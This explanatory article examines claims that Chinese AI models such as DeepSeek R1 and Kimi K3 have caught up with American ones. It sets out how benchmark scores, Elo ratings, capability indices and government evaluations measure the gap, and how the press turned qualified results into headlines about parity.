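# How claims that rival AI models have caught up shape the AI race and policy

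## What it means to say a rival AI model has caught up

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, come mostly from a small number of American and Chinese developers. The strongest have usually been American, and investors, journalists and officials have long watched for signs that a Chinese developer had caught up. In January 2025, many of them concluded that DeepSeek, a little-known company in Hangzhou, had done so. It had released a model named R1 that anyone could download, and published scores close to those of a leading model from the American company OpenAI. A week after the release, the chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion of market value in a day, the largest such loss of any company in history according to Semafor's *US tech stocks tumble following launch of China's DeepSeek* (2025). People have repeated the claim that China has caught up, or nearly, after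 later Chinese releases, and have used it to argue about chip exports, regulation, safety and investment.

People who say a rival AI model has caught up may be referring to its test scores, its usefulness at work, its developer's ability to make the next advance, or the computing power its developer has to serve customers on a large scale. A developer can catch up on one of these and remain far behind on another.

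### Some basic terms

Most claims that a rival model has caught up begin with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Developers run the same benchmark on different models to compare them. Two models have benchmark parity if their scores on published tests are equal or nearly equal, even if they perform differently in ordinary use. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Companies keep some models private, so outsiders can compare only models at the public frontier, meaning the most capable ones that have been released.

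A fast follower is a developer that reproduces capabilities soon after a leader has shown them. One way it can do this is distillation, training a model on the outputs or judgments of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but it becomes contentious when the stronger model belongs to a competitor that has not agreed.

DeepSeek's R1 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and run it. OpenAI's o1, the model DeepSeek compared it with, is closed. Customers use it through OpenAI's website or its API, a paid connection for other companies' software.

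Export controls here are US rules, first imposed in October 2022, that restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China and other countries. The chips are mostly Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), which developers use to train and run models. According to *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout* (Kahn, 2025), DeepSeek acquired 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the controls cut off the supply. It trained V3, the model on which it built R1, on the H800, a chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with the rules.

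### DeepSeek, V3 and R1

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also built High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades using mathematical models and that paid for DeepSeek's early work. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translation of an interview Liang gave in July 2024, shows a company with little interest in consumer products. Liang wanted to do research toward artificial general intelligence and publish the results.

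DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose chat model, on 26 December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), which makes it cheaper to run. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 was comparable to the general-purpose American models of the time. It scored 88.5 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 87.2 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 88.3 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It was well ahead of both in mathematics but behind Claude at fixing bugs in real software. In its announcement, DeepSeek (2024) welcomed a narrowing gap "between open and closed models" and did not mention China or the United States.

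R1 followed on 20 January 2025. Like o1, it is a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek made it. The model wrote sixteen answers to each training question. On mathematics and code, a program checked the answers against a known solution or test cases. Training made answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. A forerunner, R1-Zero, learned this way without any human worked examples, and its accuracy on problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek added human-style examples and further rounds of training for R1.

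DeepSeek (2025) opened its release note with "Performance on par with OpenAI-o1". Further down, it made the narrower claim that R1 was on par in "Math, code, and reasoning tasks".

### Equal scores on chosen tests

The narrower statement was largely true. Guo and colleagues compared R1 with the version of o1 labeled 1217:

| Test | What the model has to do | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8 | 79.2 |
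| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems of mixed difficulty | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| Codeforces (rating) | Programming contests | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair faults in real software | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider Polyglot | Edit code in several languages | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SimpleQA | Short questions on obscure facts | 30.1 | 47.0 |

AIME 2024 has thirty problems, so R1's lead there amounts to less than a fifth of one problem. The two models were practically equal in mathematics and contest programming. They were far apart on obscure facts, which SimpleQA tests, so an announcement that led with SimpleQA could not have claimed parity.

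Guo and colleagues also acknowledge weaknesses in the comparison. They took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports instead of running the model themselves, because its API is hard to reach from mainland China, so the two models were not tested under the same conditions. They removed from the training data any text that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test question, but this filter misses paraphrases, and they concede that tests published before 2024 may have leaked into the training data. Such leaks could also have inflated other developers' scores on old tests. Some support for the comparison came from outside the company. On 24 January, R1 tied for first place with o1 and a Google model in a Chatbot Arena ranking that corrects for length and formatting and is based on users' votes between two anonymous answers.

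### Equal usefulness in work

A model can match another on an exam and still be less useful as an assistant. A firm that wanted R1 to look things up and act on them could not have learned about its weaknesses from its AIME score. R1 could not use tools such as search engines or calculators. It was sensitive to the wording of a request, did worse when the user supplied examples, and sometimes reasoned at great length about simple questions. DeepSeek had also given it little training in software engineering, because checking each attempt at such a task takes so long.

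R1's advantage was its price. VentureBeat's *Open source DeepSeek R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1* reports that OpenAI charged $60 for a million tokens of o1's output, about 27 times the $2.19 DeepSeek charged for R1's. A business with millions of routine queries may well find a slightly weaker model more useful at that price, especially since the license lets the business modify it. So in this second sense, R1 was behind o1 for some buyers and ahead of it for others, and no single score could show which was better for a given buyer.

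The disagreement came up again in July 2026 over Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI. In DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), the technology specialist Alvin Graylin said that for 98% of customers, a difference of one or two percent is not worth paying 10 to 20 times more. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, compared distillation to schools that teach students to pass tests, where students can score very well but learn little. Graylin's 98% looks more like a figure of speech than a measurement, and his argument assumes that a small difference in scores means a small difference in real work, which Neaher doubts.

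### Equal ability to produce the next advance

Liang discussed this meaning in the 2024 interview, half a year before R1. He said people often put China one or two years behind the United States, but "the real gap is the difference between originality and imitation." A follower that reaches each milestone a few months late could keep doing so indefinitely without ever leading.

R1 is mixed evidence on whether DeepSeek was only following OpenAI. OpenAI had first shown that training a model to reason at length makes it much better at mathematics and code, and DeepSeek reproduced the result, which makes it a fast follower in the strict sense. V3 may also have learned indirectly from OpenAI's models, since the web pages in its training data included many answers those models had written. Guo and colleagues say that DeepSeek did not include them on purpose. But R1-Zero showed publicly that reinforcement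 learning without human examples could produce this kind of reasoning, and DeepSeek published the method in detail. DeepSeek had also earlier redesigned the attention mechanism, the part of a model that relates words to one another, cutting its memory use to between 5% and 13% of the usual design's. Liang told his interviewer that the redesign was quite ordinary among the innovations appearing daily in the United States.

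Benchmarks are poorly suited to showing whether a rival has caught up, because they compare only released models at one date. Tang Jie, co-founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, warned in eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* that the gap "may in fact be widening", since Chinese companies publish many of their best models and American companies hold theirs back. Tang could not see those unreleased models, so this is an inference. But if one side releases nearly everything it has and the other does not, a comparison of public models will make the first look closer to the second than it is.

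### Equal computing power and deployment

DeepSeek's R1 matched o1 in mathematics, but on 6 February 2025, seventeen days after releasing it, the company stopped letting API customers add money to their accounts. Reuters' *DeepSeek temporarily suspends API service top-ups* (2025) attributed the suspension to a shortage of server capacity.

DeepSeek later disclosed that V3 and R1 together occupied at most 278 servers over 24 hours at the end of February, according to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*. Each server had eight H800 chips, for a total of 2,224. For contrast, Kahn cites the cluster that Elon Musk's company xAI had built in Tennessee, with 100,000 of the more powerful H100 chips. The two figures are not directly comparable, because xAI built its cluster to train models, while DeepSeek's figure covers only the chips it used to answer customers.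 DeepSeek owned more chips than that, but nobody outside the company knew how many more. ChinaTalk relays an analyst's guess of more than 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, about half the number in xAI's cluster.

The suspension proves little by itself, because a sudden rush of users can overload any company. It is stronger evidence alongside Liang's statement the previous July that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". An American company in the same position could have bought or rented more of the best chips, which DeepSeek could not lawfully buy.

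Open weights only partly weaken the point. Other firms can run R1 on their own machines, so its spread did not depend on DeepSeek's servers. Kahn wrote that R1 was small enough to run on a laptop. That is true of the smallest of the six models DeepSeek distilled from R1, which has 1.5 billion parameters, but not of the full model, which has 671 billion. DeepSeek compared even the two largest distilled models with o1-mini, OpenAI's less capable reasoning model, rather than with o1.

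Computing power affects a developer's next advance as well as its ability to serve users. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, pointed out that a developer with more chips can run more experiments and sample more answers from each model, however efficient its methods are. Liang seems to agree. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* (July 2026) describes minutes of an investor meeting in which Liang traced every difference in talent, models and applications to computing resources, and said DeepSeek had about a twentieth of the American leaders' resources. DeepSeek had not confirmed the minutes. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* treats them as genuine and relays reports that Liang was furious at the leak and paused a funding round, which suggests that the minutes are real.

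Chinese chips had not caught up by then. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* reports that practitioners at a Shanghai conference that month said processors from Huawei, China's main alternative to Nvidia, were roughly two generations behind. They also said Chinese developers still trained their largest models mostly on foreign hardware, which they accessed through partners abroad.

### Later Chinese releases

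Six later models recur in the argument.

| Model | Developer | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | November 2025 |
| DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek | 2026, before mid-July |
| GLM-5.2 | Zhipu AI | About June 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 16 July 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 23 October 2026 |

For the last two models, the date is when users could first access them through Moonshot's own service. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that the weights of Kimi K3 came out on 27 July. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that when K3.1 Pro appeared in October, the company promised to release its weights by 4 November. News that an open-weight model has reached the frontier can therefore circulate for a week or more before anyone outside the company can download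 the model.

### From score to decision

A test score tends to lose its qualifications as it passes in stages to a government. DeepSeek's R1 model began with a set of test results that included exceptions. Engineers discussed the results on message boards, and some people at the World Economic Forum in Davos were already citing R1 as a reason for countries such as the United States to redouble their efforts in AI, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek’s Sudden Fame Strains Its Systems and Draws Attacks* (2025). By 27 January the press was reporting more simply that DeepSeek's models appeared to rival the best of any American company at a fraction of the training cost. The claim had by then produced perceived parity, the belief among investors, journalists or officials that a follower has caught up, whether or not it is true. Investors sold Nvidia's shares on that belief. Critics of the export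 controls took it as evidence that the controls had failed or backfired, and so drew the opposite policy conclusion from the people at Davos.

The stages followed one another faster with Kimi K3. Fortune's headline, *Moonshots Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable level territory* (2026), put the model at about the level of Claude Fable 5, then one of Anthropic's most advanced models, but the article described a shrinking gap. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* placed K3 just behind Fable 5 on many benchmarks. DW reported that within a week of the launch, President Donald Trump was threatening to block American access to Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned of sanctions over alleged intellectual property theft.

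## How the gap is measured, and why the answers differ

Between April and July 2026, published estimates put the best Chinese models 2.7%, eight months or six weeks behind the best American ones. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests, how an evaluator combines the results into one number, and the rule for converting that number into months. The estimates also concern different models, but that explains little of the disagreement. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released on 24 April, was about two months behind on one index and more than eight on another.

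### A percentage of a rating

The 2.7% comes from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, and circulated through articles such as Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). The figure is based on ratings that Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, calculates from its users' votes. The top American model was rated 1,503 and the top Chinese model 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7% of the Chinese model's rating.

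Arena's ratings work like chess Elo ratings, where only the difference between two ratings matters. If the difference is d, the higher-rated model's chance of winning a vote is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). With a 39-point difference, users would prefer the American model's answer to the Chinese model's in about 56 out of 100 comparisons.

The percentage, by contrast, depends on where the scale starts, which is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the ratings would predict the same votes, but the percentage would fall to 1.6%. If it subtracted 1,000, the percentage would rise to 8.4%. Temperatures have the same problem: 20°C is 100% more than 10°C, but in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50, a difference of 36%.

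A 56% win rate is a real but fairly small lead, and only in votes. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that an Elo rating gives the chance of beating an opponent and does not translate into an amount of ability. Two models can both answer an ordinary question well, so voters choose on style, even if the models are far apart on problems that few users ask about.

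### One scale for many benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, tries to measure general ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It borrows from item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI estimates one number for each model, its capability C, and two for each benchmark, a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

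1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the expected score rises with capability. Epoch compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. To go from an expected 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

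Epoch fits all these numbers together to match the observed scores as closely as possible, rather than assigning the difficulties by hand. A benchmark on which nearly every model scores close to 100% does little to distinguish the strong models, and a good result on a hard benchmark counts for more than another good result on an easy one.

This scale has an arbitrary zero too. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and warns that a score means nothing on its own. Scores also change when new results come in. In Epoch AI's data from around May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was 7.8 points ahead of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. By 1 September, its lead had grown to 10.7 points.

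Epoch's method cannot correct for developers training their models to do well on well-known tests. Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, its index understates the gap. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. The larger gap on private benchmarks is consistent with Epoch's evidence, but private and public tests may also differ in subject and difficulty, so training to the test may not explain the whole difference.

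### Turning points into months

Evaluators usually convert a lead in points into time, because points are of little help to a government estimating how long an advantage will last. The commentator scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes two measures. The backward-looking gap is the time since the leaders first had the capability that the follower has now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower is expected to take to reach the leaders' current capability. Most published figures are backward-looking, because past release dates are known, whereas a forward-looking gap has to be forecast.

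Even the backward-looking gap depends on which date the evaluator counts from. Because models come out at intervals, a follower's score usually falls between those of two earlier American models. The evaluator can count from the release of the stronger model, from the release of the weaker one, or from the date when a smooth line drawn through the American scores reached the follower's level.

The measured gap can depend heavily on which model it is counted from. In Epoch AI's figures of 1 September 2026, DeepSeek's R1 has an ECI of 139.7, between OpenAI's o1-mini (136.6, released in September 2024) and o1 (142.7, released that December). R1 was therefore 34 days behind counting from o1 and 130 days behind counting from o1-mini. The same table could support a report that China was one month behind in January 2025 or a report that it was four months behind.

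A smooth line avoids this jumpiness but hides sudden changes. The American frontier has risen by about 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, so one point represents roughly 26 days of progress. Epoch's comparison of open and closed models from January to May 2026 gives an average difference of 8 points, which is nearly seven months at that rate, but an average lag of four months.

### Kimi K3 in July 2026

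Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shows how much these choices can change the answer for a single model. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks when it launched K3 on 16 July. According to scaling01's count, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. All three American models were then less than two months old.

However, Moonshot chose the benchmarks. Twelve tested vision, eight tested coding, and twelve tested agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task in many steps. None tested cybersecurity, biology or the handling of very long documents, and they included little advanced mathematics. The results support the narrower claim that K3 was close to the frontier in coding. When Epoch ran its own FrontierMath test, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

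The six-week figure comes from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The index combined the results of nine evaluations at the time (Artificial Analysis, 2026). K3's score fell between those of Opus 4.8, which was 49 days old, and Fable 5, which was 37 days old. scaling01 interpolated between them and got a gap of 1.48 months. Fitting smooth lines through each country's best models instead gave 2.9 months.

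According to scaling01, this index is a poor measure of general ability because the company behind it sets the weights by hand, gives 58% of the weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, and ignores how hard each test is. But scaling01 concedes in the same post that the index's rankings match users' experience well. A company choosing a model for routine work may therefore learn more from the six-week lag on this index than from a longer lag on research mathematics.

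From the first few results, scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.5 for K3, which put it about 5.3 months behind. Epoch AI's later figures give a similar lag. They put K3's ECI at 157.3, between GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2, released on 5 February) and GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6, released on 5 March), and interpolating between those dates gives 4.9 months. K3's own margin of error, from 154.7 to 159.7, corresponds to a lag of roughly four to seven months. A lag of 4.9 months is short by past standards. An earlier Epoch comparison found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four.

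scaling01 also asked when a Chinese model would reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched for selected partners on 7 April 2026. Epoch had no score for it, so scaling01 converted the score from Anthropic's own version of the index and got about 161. A trend line through the best Chinese models reaches that level on 7 March 2027, eleven months after the launch. The margin of error runs from just under nine months to just over fourteen. A trend line through Moonshot's models alone gives 8.6 months.

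This forecast is much less secure than the backward-looking estimate because it assumes that Chinese progress continues at its past rate and depends on a converted score for a model the public could not test. Epoch's later figures neither confirm nor overturn it. They still have no entry for Mythos Preview, but they include Fable 5, which scaling01 took to be a slightly weaker relative. Fable 5 and K3 both moved up in Epoch's revision, and the gap between them grew from about 4.5 points to 5.2, so the revised scores give no reason to shorten the forecast.

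Commentators also disagreed about whether K3 departed from the existing trend among Chinese models. *On Kimi K3* (thezvi) places its preliminary ECI score exactly on that trend and describes its practical performance as weaker than its benchmark scores suggest. On that reading, K3 was about as good as expected for a model of its size, and Moonshot could not soon repeat the gain it got from building a bigger model.

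### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The eight months come from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro in April on nine benchmarks in five domains, running the model on its own rented chips with the settings DeepSeek recommends. These are the percentages of tasks that V4 Pro and two American models solved:

| Test | Domain | V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
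|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Abstract reasoning | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA Diamond | Natural sciences | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97 | 92 | 100 |
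| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96 | 94 | 99 |

CAISI combined the results using a method similar to Epoch's but simpler, with a capability for each model and a difficulty for each task but no separate slope. Each 200-point increase on the resulting scale triples a model's odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about twelve times V4 Pro's odds on the same task. CAISI judged V4 Pro to be similar to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own published results put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

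V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests and came within a point on a fifth. It fell well behind on cybersecurity, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. Those three tests carry half the total weight, because CAISI weights each domain equally and cybersecurity and abstract reasoning have only one test each. If all nine tests were weighted equally, the three would carry a third, and V4 Pro would look somewhat closer to Opus 4.6. There is a case for CAISI's choice, since the three mathematics contests do little to distinguish strong models, which all score above 90% on them.

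Outsiders cannot check all of CAISI's results. PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite command-line programs in another programming language, is CAISI's own test and is not public, so critics can reasonably ask why they should trust an American government agency's results on a Chinese product. The ARC-AGI-2 tasks are also withheld, though they belong to an outside foundation. On the cybersecurity test, CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score from a subset of the tasks.

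Secrecy does, however, guard against training to the test. CAISI also committed to the suite before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond to rule out a mistake in how it ran the model. The best reason to believe the result is that Epoch's figures agree with it. Epoch scores V4 Pro at 149.2, just below GPT-5's 150, and GPT-5 came out eight and a half months before V4 Pro. Some of the underlying tests probably overlap, so the check is not fully independent, but PortBench alone cannot explain the result.

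It is less certain that China as a whole was as far behind as V4 Pro. CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 four days earlier, and Epoch scores K2.6 almost two points higher. The best American score hardly moved between August and November 2025, so those two points change the date of the matching American model by more than three months. Measured from the next stronger American model, K2.6 was only five months behind. On Epoch's smooth trend line, K2.6 was 7.6 months behind and V4 Pro 9.2. Eight months is a fair estimate of China's lag in the spring of 2026, give or take a couple of months.

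V4 Pro's gap looks much smaller on the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) scored it at 52, compared with 54 for K2.6 and 60 for GPT-5.5. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb calculated that this score made V4 Pro equal to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and only 2.2 months behind, the smallest gap on record for an open-weight model on that index. V4 Pro may well have been two months behind on everyday tasks and eight months behind on the hardest ones, so neither figure should be used in place of the other.

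### Unreleased models

All these estimates count from the day a model becomes available, but developers have working models before then. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. The public could first use a model of similar strength on 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5. If a Chinese model reached that level on scaling01's projected date in March 2027, the lag would be about nine months from the release of Fable 5, eleven from the launch of Mythos Preview, and more than twelve from its first internal use.

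Backward-looking gaps are less sensitive to secret models. A secret model far above K3 does not change the date on which American developers first reached K3's level. That date does depend on how long they tested the older models that K3 matched before releasing them. Chinese developers also test models before release, so only the difference between the two delays affects the gap. Calculating that difference would require reliable dates from both sides, and scaling01's suggestion that more thorough American safety testing could add a month is a guess.

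Holding models back has a larger effect on impressions. In July, scaling01 argued that nobody would have talked about China catching up if Anthropic and OpenAI had already released Fable 5.1 and GPT-6, which had presumably finished training. Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, 47 days after K3. A Chinese model can therefore seem to have caught up just because it launches late in the interval between two American releases.

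### The gap at the end of 2026

Moonshot's next large model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, narrowed the gap further. When it appeared on 23 October, Willison reported that it scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both at 53. Six weeks later it was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on that index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). New American models explain at least part of the change. Artificial Analysis also sometimes replaces tests in the index, which makes scores from different months hard to compare.

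For that reason, machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka used the Progress Index, a separate Artificial Analysis scale meant for comparisons over time, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). For each open-weight model, Raschka looked up the first publicly available closed model that had scored at least as high. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro had a score of 337, a level that Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368.

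The 93 days include 29 that passed after Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The lag was 64 days on that date, or 52 days counted from the model's first appearance in October. All three figures are correct for the same model on the same index. A follower's lag grows by a day every day until it releases something better, so a launch-day figure usually makes it look closer to the leader. By the same method, K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in July, about twice the six weeks that scaling01 had found on the company's other index.

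K3.1 Pro also offers an early test of the forecast about Mythos Preview. It scored above Fable 5, the nearest public equivalent, on the Progress Index about seven months after Mythos Preview's launch; scaling01 had projected eleven. Chinese progress may have sped up, but the result may equally reflect the choice of index, since K3's gap had already looked smaller on Artificial Analysis's scales than on Epoch's.

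Raschka's figures compare open models with closed ones, which is slightly different from comparing China with the United States. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December, three months further back than K3.1 Pro. Some Chinese developers also keep models closed. Alibaba, for example, has offered Qwen3-Max only through its API.

In cybersecurity the lag is longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that on 16 October the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from China's Zhipu AI, and that it matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. That summer, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested the model's predecessor, GLM-5.2, and found a lag of about four months on short, narrow tasks and about seven on longer simulated attacks. Earlier open models had lagged by six to ten months. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was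 probably the best open-weight model for cybersecurity when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

For people defending software against attacks, the size of the lag may matter less than what the trailing model can already do. In October, Epoch used GLM-5.3 to develop working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. Each attack cost about $1,000.

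## How the press reported that China had caught up

On 27 January 2025, newspapers around the world reported that a Chinese company had matched the best American AI models for less than $6 million. These reports combined DeepSeek's claims about two different models. DeepSeek had given the cost in a December paper on V3, and had claimed to match OpenAI's o1 when it released R1 in January. It had qualified both claims, but developers, investors and reporters dropped most of the qualifications as they passed the story on.

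### How the DeepSeek story spread

In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek described V3 as comparable to leading closed models and said its full training cost $5.576 million. In the same paragraph, it said this figure excluded the cost of earlier research and experiments.

Software developers quickly noticed the cost. On 26 December, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, posted that DeepSeek had trained a frontier-grade model on "a joke of a budget", according to Maginative. Willison, in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, concluded that a frontier-class model, at least by 2024's standards, could now be trained for less than $6 million. Neither repeated DeepSeek's statement that its figure excluded some costs, but both compared V3's training run with another training run, the one for Meta's Llama 3. Karpathy also made his praise conditional on V3 doing well in informal use.

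Reports on R1 also began to drop the attribution. On 25 January, an article excerpted by AllSides (2025), a site that compares coverage from left and right, cited a DeepSeek paper for R1's wins on several mathematics and reasoning tests. The next sentence made a broader claim without attribution, describing DeepSeek as a serious rival to Western companies on capability, cost and openness.

DeepSeek's phone app then overtook ChatGPT at the top of the free chart in Apple's US App Store. The ranking was independent evidence of the app's popularity, but not of its ability. Dawn's *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025) called it the "top-rated" free app, which suggests a judgment of quality, although the chart mainly reflects downloads. Dawn also reported that the app ran on V3. Readers could easily attribute R1's scores, V3's cost and the app's popularity to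 a single product, and conclude that it was as good as o1, very cheap to make and more popular than ChatGPT.

Investors introduced the idea of a rivalry between countries. On Sunday 26 January, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted, "Deepseek R1 is AI's Sputnik moment." The post did not mention China or claim that anyone had caught up. At nine the next morning in New York, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’* (Hetzner, 2025) presented the post as a warning and said R1 suggested China had caught up with the United States and might be about to overtake it. DeepSeek had claimed only that one of its models was on par with one of OpenAI's in mathematics, code and reasoning.

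### The Sputnik comparison

When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957, the United States had not yet put anything into orbit, so the Soviet Union was clearly ahead. OpenAI had released reasoning models the September before R1 came out, so comparing R1 to Sputnik made a fast follower look like a leader. The comparison also made a company funded by a hedge fund look like a state program.

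*What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, argues that the release was not a turning point in the competition. Monash Lens' *DeepSeek's AI* (2025) argues that the metaphors in the coverage help lay readers understand a complex subject but can raise hopes and fears beyond what the evidence warrants.

The Sputnik comparison works better as a description of the American reaction. Rampell (2025), in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*, published by Andreessen's firm, pointed out that Sputnik did little except beep. It mattered because it frightened the US government into a crash program that put men on the moon by 1969. On this reading, an alarm can be useful even if it exaggerates the rival's position. Nover reports in *What DeepSeek means for the US-China AI war* that on the evening of 27 January, President Trump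 similarly called DeepSeek's release a wake-up call for American industry, and also a positive development because the model was cheap.

Chinese official outlets were critical of the Sputnik comparison. In *DeepSeek shrugs at Sputnik metaphor*, a column in the state-owned China Daily, Zhou (2025) asked DeepSeek's model about it and reported its advice not to be swayed by labels. In July 2026, People's Daily Online's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026) still objected that the comparison belonged to the Cold War. By then, some Western commentators had also become less enthusiastic about it. A year after R1, Siegler's *DeepSought* called the episode more of a hiccup, but still important because it had taught people something.

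### The training cost of $5.6 million

DeepSeek calculated the cost by multiplying the number of GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) by an assumed rental price of $2:

| Stage of training | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, in which the model learns from a large body of text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension, so that it can handle longer documents | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
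| Post-training, which makes it a useful assistant | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Pre-training took 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, and DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens. On its cluster of 2,048 H800 chips, that comes to about 54 days.

DeepSeek recorded the chip hours it used but assumed the hourly price. It trained V3 on its own cluster, so the $5.576 million is an estimate of what renting the chips would have cost. At $3 an hour, the same run would have cost $8.4 million. The figure also leaves out the purchase of the chips, salaries, and the experiments DeepSeek needed to design the run. In a report carried by the public radio station WFDD (2025), Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared this to drug development, where the cost of a drug includes the clinical trials that failed as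 well as the one that worked.

Some people suspected DeepSeek of inventing the number. Epoch AI checked it by estimating how much arithmetic the run needed. Training takes roughly six operations for each active parameter and each token, so 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens require about 3 × 10^24 operations. The reported chips could do that in the reported time by running at only 23% of their maximum speed. That rate is modest, so the reported hours are, if anything, high for a model of this design. Epoch found no evidence that DeepSeek had understated them.

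Many reports attached the figure to the wrong model. SiliconANGLE (2025), for example, gave $5.6 million as the cost of R1, although DeepSeek had not yet published a cost for that model. Epoch estimated that turning V3 into R1 took about another $1 million of GPU time, so the rounded figure of $6 million in many headlines happened to be about right for R1 if it meant only the chip time for the final runs.

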